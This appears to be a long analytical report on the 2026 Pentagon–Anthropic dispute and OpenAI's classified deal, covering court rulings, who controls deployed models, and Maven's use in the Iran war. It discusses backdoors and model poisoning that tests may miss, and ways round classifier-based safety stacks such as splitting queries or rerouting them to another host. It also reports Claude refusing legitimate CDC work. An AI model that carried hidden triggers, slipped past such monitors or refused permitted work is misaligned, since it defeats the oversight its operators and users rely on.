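The contract talks were already in trouble before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it could offer Claude on GenAI.mil only if it dropped all its usage restrictions and accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

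In early December Michael asked Amodei whether, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. Officials later named the exchange and the raid as the two flashpoints of the dispute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone who believed the administration's version already thought Anthropic wanted a say in live operations, which may explain why a question about Venezuela sounded like a threat.

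On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Three days later he said in a speech that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei replied to Michael by email on 15 January with a detailed case for the two limits, based on how Anthropic's models behave and where they fail.

Amodei defended the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance. He argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed. He added that "to our knowledge" neither limit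 had held back the military's use of Claude. Anthropic could not claim more than that because it had no access to the prompts.

The senior official who spoke to Axios objected that both limits had grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Another told Semafor that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave some support to the complaint about grey areas, telling Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Asaro also suggested, less charitably, that officials might want these uses and prefer not to say so.

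Albergotti compared Anthropic unfavourably with a fighter jet maker, which warns the military about the plane's limits but does not ask for a guarantee that pilots will respect them. The comparison is a reasonable argument against a contractual ban on autonomous weapons, because the armed forces bear much of the risk if the weapons fail. It is a weaker argument when applied to surveillance, because the people at risk are citizens who are not party to the contract.

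Pentagon officials told Fox News that the two limits were not at the centre of the dispute. That is hard to reconcile with three months of emails in which Michael and Amodei negotiated contract language about them. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

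Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help move the military to another provider. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

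## March to November 2026: what court filings show about control after deployment

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk when Michael sent that hopeful email. The designation bars a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work on them. Hegseth made it under two laws. Section 3252 protects the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal procurement, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Hegseth had also announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to do that, and the government later conceded this in court. Challenges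 under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there over the designation under that law and in a federal district court in California over everything else.

The two lawsuits produced the best public evidence of who controls a frontier model on a classified network, because each side had to put its technical claims in writing and the other side could respond to them.

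### Anthropic's sworn account

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, gave the fullest description of the company's control after deployment. In March he declared that Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation and cannot read what military users type (AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)). He also knew the host's side of the arrangement. Before he joined Anthropic in 2025, he spent six years at Amazon Web Services overseeing AI deployments for government customers, some of them classified, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*.

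His account fits how these models work. A trained model is a large file of numbers, which don't change when the model answers a question. A copy on a closed network will therefore behave next month as it does today. To interfere from outside, Anthropic would need either a connection into the network or a hidden mechanism in the model that the company could trigger later.

Ramasamy also said that Anthropic needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider to deliver a new version of Claude. He didn't name the provider, but it was Amazon. The host can therefore block a developer's update, a power that doesn't appear in usage policies or press releases.

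Before approving a new model, testers at the Pentagon and the cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with baseline results and with answers written by people. Anthropic's only role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, which are one of the few ways it can learn what the military wants. If testers complained that a new model refused to summarise interrogation reports, for example, Anthropic would learn that somebody planned to use it for that, but not what happened once the model was in use.

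Ramasamy is not a neutral witness. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the designations could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and its defence was much easier if it had no power over deployed models. But the government, which had its own copies of Claude and its own engineers, offered no evidence against him. The court noted that the government's lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing when it suited their argument. The larger gap in the evidence is that the court heard about these systems from Anthropic and the Pentagon, not from Amazon or Palantir. His declarations are good evidence of what Anthropic cannot do, but much weaker evidence of what Amazon and Palantir can do.

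### What the Pentagon claimed and later dropped

The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or back doors. He did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model on a classified network.

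On 17 March Michael repeated the claim under oath, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. Ramasamy's declaration became public on 20 March. Four days later Michael signed a second declaration that omitted the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

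The Pentagon's lawyers now argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version of its model to misbehave, which they called "model poisoning". The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In his second declaration he traced this to the meeting on 4 December 2025, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic disputes that account of the missile-defence conversation. Even if Michael is right, he was describing a contract term, and no software would have stopped an officer from using Claude without calling.

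### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She struck down the section 3252 designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She did not order the Pentagon to buy or keep Claude.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts and hacking. Openly stating restrictions in a contract negotiation is quite different, and she saw no reason to expect a company that did so to turn to sabotage.

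She considered Anthropic's control before and after delivery separately. The undisputed evidence was that the company can do nothing to a model after delivering it. Before delivery, it could in theory hide a flaw, but so could many other suppliers of military software, and the Pentagon decides when to install each new version. She reasoned that a possible flaw in a model that nobody had installed could not be an emergency.

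Lin's finding that the Pentagon's tests were adequate is weaker than it sounds. She noted that the government offered nothing to contradict Anthropic's evidence on this point, so she did not have to decide how good the tests are. The Pentagon may have had reasons not to describe weaknesses in its testing in a public court file.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less receptive to Anthropic from the beginning. On 8 April all three judges, including the one who later dissented, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic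 PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

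The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" took on the hostile sense of the words before it. Katsas gave it a neutral meaning, to "arrange, operate, or control" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Under that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design, whatever the reason (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he regarded the manipulation as a "certainty", not just a risk, because Anthropic openly restricts Claude (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

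Under this reading, Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch did not help it. The majority answered that each new version carries whatever Anthropic trained into it, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026)). The military could protect itself from future training by keeping an old model, but that model would become increasingly outdated.

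Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had reason to fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users and the argument over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the overseas operation (the raid in Venezuela).

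Neither the refusals nor the dispute over Venezuela is strong evidence of how Claude behaves on a classified network. The best-documented refusals came from the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from Claude Gov. The Venezuela dispute was about what the contract allowed rather than the model's behaviour. The refusals do show that Anthropic's choices can obstruct legitimate government work without anyone intending it. Refusals would be a much more serious problem in missile defence than in public health, because nobody would have time to rephrase the question.

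The majority also rejected the argument that the Pentagon should have tried a milder measure. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not need "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The Pentagon apparently could not easily tell where its own suppliers were using the model, and Anthropic could not see this either.

Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. She argued that the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress meant deliberately deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

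Her warning could apply to intermediaries too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by saying it would cut off a customer that did not pay. A cloud provider has far more direct control than Anthropic because it can stop a running service, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200. If the ability to withhold or restrict a product is enough, most companies between a developer and a soldier could qualify as supply chain risks. The Pentagon would still have to find that the risk threatens national security and that no milder measure would work, but the majority required little proof of the latter.

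The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But on free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, while Katsas found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

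On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the dissent and the conflict with the California court improved Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the case was still open and the designation remained in force.

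### Who controls what

The table applies this evidence to the arrangement Palantir and Anthropic announced in 2024, with Claude running on Amazon's cloud inside Palantir's software on a classified network. "Sworn" marks a claim that Ramasamy made and the government did not dispute. "Manuals" marks a claim from Palantir's documents for general customers, so the military version may differ.

| Part of the system | Who controls it | Evidence |
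|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic sets them in training but cannot reach or change the delivered copy, which Amazon or Palantir stores | Sworn for Anthropic, inference for who stores them |
| Version | Anthropic decides which versions exist, the Pentagon and Amazon approve them, and the customer's administrators choose among those on offer | Sworn, except for the administrators' choice (manuals) |
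| Updates | Anthropic trains a replacement, and the government or Amazon can refuse it | Sworn |
| System prompt | Whoever builds the application, either Palantir's engineers or military staff | Manuals |
| Refusals | Anthropic, through training, though the builder's prompt may affect them | D.C. Circuit ruling, and inference for the prompt |
| Filters | Anthropic supplies a monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them, and it cannot read the scores | Sworn, with nothing public on any filters that Amazon or Palantir added |
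| Tool access | The builder and the customer's administrators | Manuals |
| Logs | Palantir and the customer, and possibly Amazon, but not Anthropic | Sworn for Anthropic, manuals for Palantir, inference for Amazon |
| Shut-off | The customer and Palantir, and probably Amazon, but not Anthropic | Sworn for Anthropic, manuals for the customer, inference for the others |

The claims about who sets the prompt and chooses the tools rest on manuals written as much for banks and factories as for armies. It is also unclear who, if anyone, reads the risk scores from the monitor, the only safeguard Anthropic placed inside the military's system. If nobody reads them, the monitor does nothing beyond producing scores.

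### Does training count as control?

The majority was right that training still affects how a model behaves on an air-gapped network, because a tendency to refuse is part of the weights copied onto that network. Scale built Defense Llama partly to get around such refusals.

It is less clear whether Anthropic used training to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon. Lin treated the limits as purely contractual, but Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both judges drew on Anthropic's statements. The company says it trains Claude to follow human values and prevents it from performing certain tasks, but it has not published a list of what Claude Gov refuses. The Pentagon could have settled the matter by giving its copy of Claude Gov fifty requests to track Americans in bulk or pick targets without review, but Lin did not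 mention any such test in the order.

Training would in any case be a poor way to enforce the limit on autonomous weapons, because that limit depends on whether a person approves the strike, and approval happens in the software around the model. Suppose a program sends Claude three radar tracks with a prompt to pick the one most likely to be hostile. The request looks the same whether an officer reads the answer or the program passes it straight to a launcher. The builder could write in the system prompt that an officer reviews every answer, but Claude could not check this. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse all such requests, but the model would then be useless for the missile defence that Anthropic says it supports.

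Control through training is also fixed in advance. Whatever Claude did during the raid in Venezuela, Anthropic had settled how the model would tend to respond by the time it finished training that version. A cloud host, by contrast, can cut off a customer after learning something new about it. Training is like fitting a truck with a speed limiter, which applies to every journey, wherever the driver is going.

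The Pentagon's remaining fear, that a model has been secretly poisoned, is harder to rule out with tests. If a new version handles all 1,000 realistic test prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails on fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 prompts of that kind, because a model with exactly that failure rate would still pass all 1,000 about 5 percent of the time. A command that sends 10,000 prompts a day could therefore see up to 30 failures a day from a model with a perfect test record. A deliberate trap would be harder to find, because it might activate only on a particular place name or date that no tester tried.

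However, this is a reason to be cautious about every developer. Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic planned such a trap, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology carried no special risk. OpenAI also kept control of its safeguards in the classified agreement it announced as Anthropic was losing its place. The military can retrain open-weight models to change what they refuse, but someone else did the original training, and a hidden trigger could survive. An army that wanted a model free of any company's choices would have to train one itself.

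A closed developer has more influence over updates, as the D.C. Circuit's argument about them shows. The Pentagon can reject a new version of Claude but can't make one, so Anthropic gains leverage by refusing to supply the next model. That leverage grows as new equipment and new methods of attack make the old model less useful.

The government's behaviour suggests how much new versions matter. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for finding and fixing weaknesses in critical software. The National Security Agency had begun deploying it within weeks, according to news reports cited by Lin. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then in two courts defending its finding that Anthropic's next model might be sabotaged.

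## February to July 2026: OpenAI's terms for classified use and contracts with every layer

On 27 February 2026, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the lawful-use term that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's.

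### What Hegseth asked of suppliers

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Hegseth ordered it in his 9 January AI strategy memo to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put the term into every department contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

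The order applies to contracts with intermediaries as well as with developers. A Microsoft cloud purchase that includes GPT-5.2 is a contract for AI services, and so is an Army licence for Palantir's software with a language model inside. If an integrator promises the Army every lawful use but its licence from the developer bans some of them, it will eventually break one of the two agreements. It therefore has a strong reason to ask for a licence without those bans or to find another developer.

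Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Program managers must buy AI systems whose parts other companies can connect to or replace without the prime contractor's help. That makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one integrator. But the 30-day rule makes the Pentagon more dependent on developers, because only they can supply the next model, and leaves little time for testing. Hegseth accepted this, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

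He did not say whether a "usage policy constraint" includes a model's refusals, which come from training or filters rather than a written rule. OpenAI's agreement depends heavily on the difference between such refusals and written rules.

### What the contract contains and what OpenAI says about it

OpenAI started negotiating on the Wednesday and signed on the Friday, according to thezvi. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The deal amended the prototype agreement OpenAI had held since June 2025, so the Pentagon's contract was directly with OpenAI.

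OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February and, after heavy criticism, two more sentences on 2 March. A few more lines are legible in the redacted copy that The Intercept obtained. Everything else known about the contract comes from OpenAI's descriptions.

| Point | Published contract text | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | The same |
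| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No use to direct autonomous weapons |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought commercially | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take over decisions that require a person's approval | No high-stakes automated decisions |
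| Intelligence agencies | None published | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Where the models run | None published | Only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones |
| Safety stack | None published, though one section headed "System Oversight" is fully redacted | OpenAI runs and updates it and decides what is in it |
| OpenAI's staff | Engineers may work at combatant commands and other warfighting support settings | Cleared engineers help users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
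| Ending the agreement | None published | OpenAI could terminate if the government broke the terms |

The weapons clause is much narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. It relies on a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and which the Pentagon can rewrite. In a July letter to Hegseth about the agreements, Democratic senator Warren (2026) noted that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. Almost all the legal opinions thezvi found disagreed, although he saw some case for this reading of Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with its date.

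OpenAI added to the uncertainty on 8 July, when its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeated the three flat bans, called them "contractual restrictions" and announced a set of principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. The principles do not rule out targeting. People need not approve each action, provided they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the time limit. A drone that hunts for tanks in one valley for two hours might be allowed, after what OpenAI calls "heightened scrutiny". That is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on directing autonomous weapons, yet Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still reporting the flat ban in November. The principles are company policy and do not change the contract, but they suggest how OpenAI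 would interpret it.

The first version's surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing authorities define it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that this wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*. The March addition covers data bought from commercial brokers. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, thought it would go beyond current law if officials applied it in good faith, which makes it the only published clause that clearly gives OpenAI something new.

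The addition still leaves gaps. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) identifies one in the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US Special Operations Command once bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking anyone. Carson found another gap in the words "tracking" and "monitoring". A determined lawyer could argue that both require persistence, so a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would be neither.

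The exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) rests on OpenAI's account of what the Pentagon "affirmed". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman said serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The February amendment had taken three days. Laperruque asked what would happen in a joint task force, or if the NSA had another unit run its questions. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command conducts military operations on computer networks and isn't an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead both it and the NSA. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used OpenAI's models through that contract.

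### How a safety stack would work on a classified network

On the day of the deal, Altman described the safety stack to employees as layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its real-world use, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). He said the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something it refused to do. Goldman relied on a person at the meeting and a written summary of it, so these remarks don't establish what terms the Pentagon signed.

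OpenAI has not published a design for the classified version, but it probably resembles the filtering on its commercial services, moved inside the secure network. A request would first reach a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise certain kinds of request, such as a request to track a person inside the United States. If the classifier let the request through, the main model would process it and could still refuse because of its training. A second classifier might check the answer. The system would record anything it blocked or flagged, and a cleared OpenAI employee would read the record on a terminal inside the network.

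The classified clouds are air-gapped and a host runs them, so requests don't travel to OpenAI even though the deployment is "cloud-only". OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance therefore depends on its cleared staff having access to the records. Those employees couldn't describe a secret operation to colleagues without clearance, or to Altman if he had none. They could probably report something general, such as that the classifier was blocking too many requests about shipping. Engineers outside could then train a better classifier, which somebody would have to carry into the classified cloud. The Pentagon and the host had to approve each new version of Claude, and they might well want the same say over a new classifier.

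Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a command sends 10,000 requests a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If the stack only flags requests, OpenAI's cleared staff have to sort through all of them. If it blocks them, about 100 legitimate requests fail every day, the sort of failure Emil Michael said he feared from Claude. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more violations.

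The Pentagon had wanted models that refuse fewer requests. The disputed document that the government released to The Intercept called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected that wording in a draft, and the Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

Even so, a working stack would be more than Anthropic had with Claude Gov's monitor, which could not block anything. OpenAI claimed that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The claim was unfair to Anthropic, which also trained its model to refuse some requests, but right about what Anthropic could see after delivery.

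The cloud-only rule is a weaker safeguard than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This is true of a drone whose radio link has been jammed. But a model in a data centre can rank radar tracks and send its choice to a launcher over a working link, and a delay of a second or two would often not matter. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the rule made no difference because a weapon would use such a model through the cloud anyway.

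### When the request comes through another company's software

An officer who uses OpenAI's models through Palantir's software may never open an OpenAI product. Palantir's system assembles the prompt and sends it to OpenAI's stack, which can evaluate only the text it receives. That text might not show who the officer is or what the software will do with the answer. A workflow that looks up one address at a time would get past a classifier as easily as it would get past a model's trained refusals. To detect the pattern, OpenAI would have to store the requests and compare them, which Palantir's privacy promises to its customers would probably rule out.

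OpenAI could refuse to serve an integrator it distrusted. But if all of Palantir's military traffic came through one account, blocking that account over one workflow would cut off every user. Engineers stationed at a command are a better source of information because they can see what people are building. However, their job under the released contract text is to help staff install and use the system, and staff may show little more to an engineer who reports them to OpenAI.

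This assumes the integrator sends its requests to the copy that OpenAI manages. The integrator might instead use the models on Microsoft's classified clouds, as Palantir has done since 2024. OpenAI's stack probably wouldn't cover those requests, because Microsoft runs and sells those models itself. The limits in OpenAI's contract apply to "the AI System", which probably means whatever OpenAI delivers under that contract. If so, a user whose request OpenAI's classifier had blocked could put the same question to the same model on Azure. OpenAI may have closed this gap in its private agreement with Microsoft, but neither company has said so.

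### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, such as DW's, listed seven companies and left out Oracle. The companies are to supply technology for both the secret networks and those the release calls "Impact Level 7".

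Earlier deals had mostly covered one layer at a time. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, separates the companies that provide models (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia) from those that provide infrastructure (Amazon and Microsoft). The two groups overlap, since Google runs its own cloud, Nvidia makes chips as well as the open-weight Nemotron models, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. Warren pointed out that Reflection, a start-up that plans to publish open-weight models, had not released one by July, and she asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen it. With Palantir's existing contracts for Maven, the Pentagon now had a direct agreement at every layer, from chips to user-facing software.

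The official reason for the deals was to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Michael had said after the raid in Venezuela that he wanted to avoid this. Warren suspected another motive and cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its conditions. Both may be true, since having seven other suppliers reduces a buyer's dependence on any one company and so gives it more leverage over that company's terms.

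The contract terms are secret. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had signed the same language, whether any got terms Anthropic had not been offered, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said in February that xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI and that Anthropic had rejected them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If xAI's contract did not get the addition that OpenAI's got in March, the Pentagon could use Grok instead of OpenAI's models to search purchased location data.

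### When a host signs for any lawful use

Amazon and Microsoft serve other companies' models, and the Pentagon's announcement refers only to "their advanced AI capabilities". This could mean only the hosts' own servers and models, in which case a developer's usage policy would still apply to its model wherever the customer had accepted it. Or it could mean everything in a host's catalogue, in which case the host would need each developer's permission or have to leave some models out. Microsoft probably has that permission for OpenAI's models, which it has sold under its own terms since 2023. Amazon would have had a problem with Claude, whose developer was suing the Pentagon over this term.

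A developer that depends on hosts to reach the military would find it harder to get a ban into the chain of contracts. Hosts used to have little reason to care whether a model came with a rule against, say, domestic tracking. But if a host has promised to allow the Pentagon every lawful use, such a rule could put it in breach of its own contract, so it will prefer models without one.

The host also gives up some discretion. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's storage under its own terms, without a court ruling that the archive was illegal. If Microsoft found something similar in a Pentagon account under a lawful-use contract, it would have to argue that the surveillance was unlawful, and US law permits a great deal of surveillance of foreigners abroad. Microsoft could still disable the account, but it would probably be breaching the contract.

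### How much control OpenAI kept

OpenAI's defenders can point to its technical safeguards, which Pentagon lawyers cannot reinterpret. A request blocked by a classifier stays blocked until someone changes the classifier or sends the request elsewhere. Lewin, on the government's side, confirmed that the contract includes "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", though he did not describe them. Thezvi thinks OpenAI oversold the agreement, but still argues that the March wording entitles the company to build its safeguards around its own reading of "surveillance", which would create a much higher practical barrier than the wording alone.

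However, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and its lawyers initially decide what is lawful. A source familiar with the deal told Axios that the restrictions reflect existing law and policy and were not meant to create new legal standards (*OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*). Thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the phrase "all lawful purposes" because they thought it would make it illegal for a developer to build a stack that deliberately refused lawful requests. If they were right, OpenAI's classifiers may block only what the contract already forbids. The published sentence is ambiguous on this point. It requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include OpenAI's stack, but also with "operational requirements", which the Pentagon sets.

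Michael wrote in a memo that he feared Anthropic would change or disable a model during an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing. Days earlier, the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI as a supplier, and OpenAI says it will run and update filters on the live system. Under the reading of "manipulate" that the D.C. Circuit adopted in September, OpenAI's stack would count as manipulation at least as clearly as Claude's training did. Either the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or it did not expect the stack to get in its way.

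OpenAI's technical control is therefore probably real but narrow, and it lasts only as long as the Pentagon tolerates it. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's safeguards blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. If they did, OpenAI could loosen them or end the contract. If it ended the contract, the Pentagon would still have Grok and Gemini under contract, and OpenAI has not claimed that it could shut off copies already running on a host's classified servers.

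OpenAI also seems to have lowered its expectations for its own oversight. In February it said that its deployment would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed its red lines. By July it wrote of "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited" and wanted government officials with the right access to oversee use, with audit logs and misuse classifiers added where the risk called for them.

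## March to December 2026: Claude is removed from Maven and Maven spreads

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Claude was then the only language model in Maven, and the military kept using it. Two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that the military would keep Claude until it had a replacement, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had called Claude a security risk, but it used the model in the war for months while engineers worked to remove it from Maven.

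### Maven in the Iran war

Officials credited Maven with much of the campaign's speed, but the published figures count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours with Maven's help | CSIS and press reports |
| More than 2,000 targets found and struck with Maven in the first 96 hours | Pentagon officials |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | The White House, on 8 April |
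| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days with Maven's help | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on 22 September |
| About 1,000 potential targets processed a day, most of them struck | Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, in March |

The White House counted every strike, whatever software the planners had used. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Stanley later said Maven played a part in all 13,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That may be true if every strike plan passed through Maven at some point, but it doesn't measure how many targets the software found. The figure for the first 96 hours, which *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* (UA.News) takes from Defense News, is more specific.

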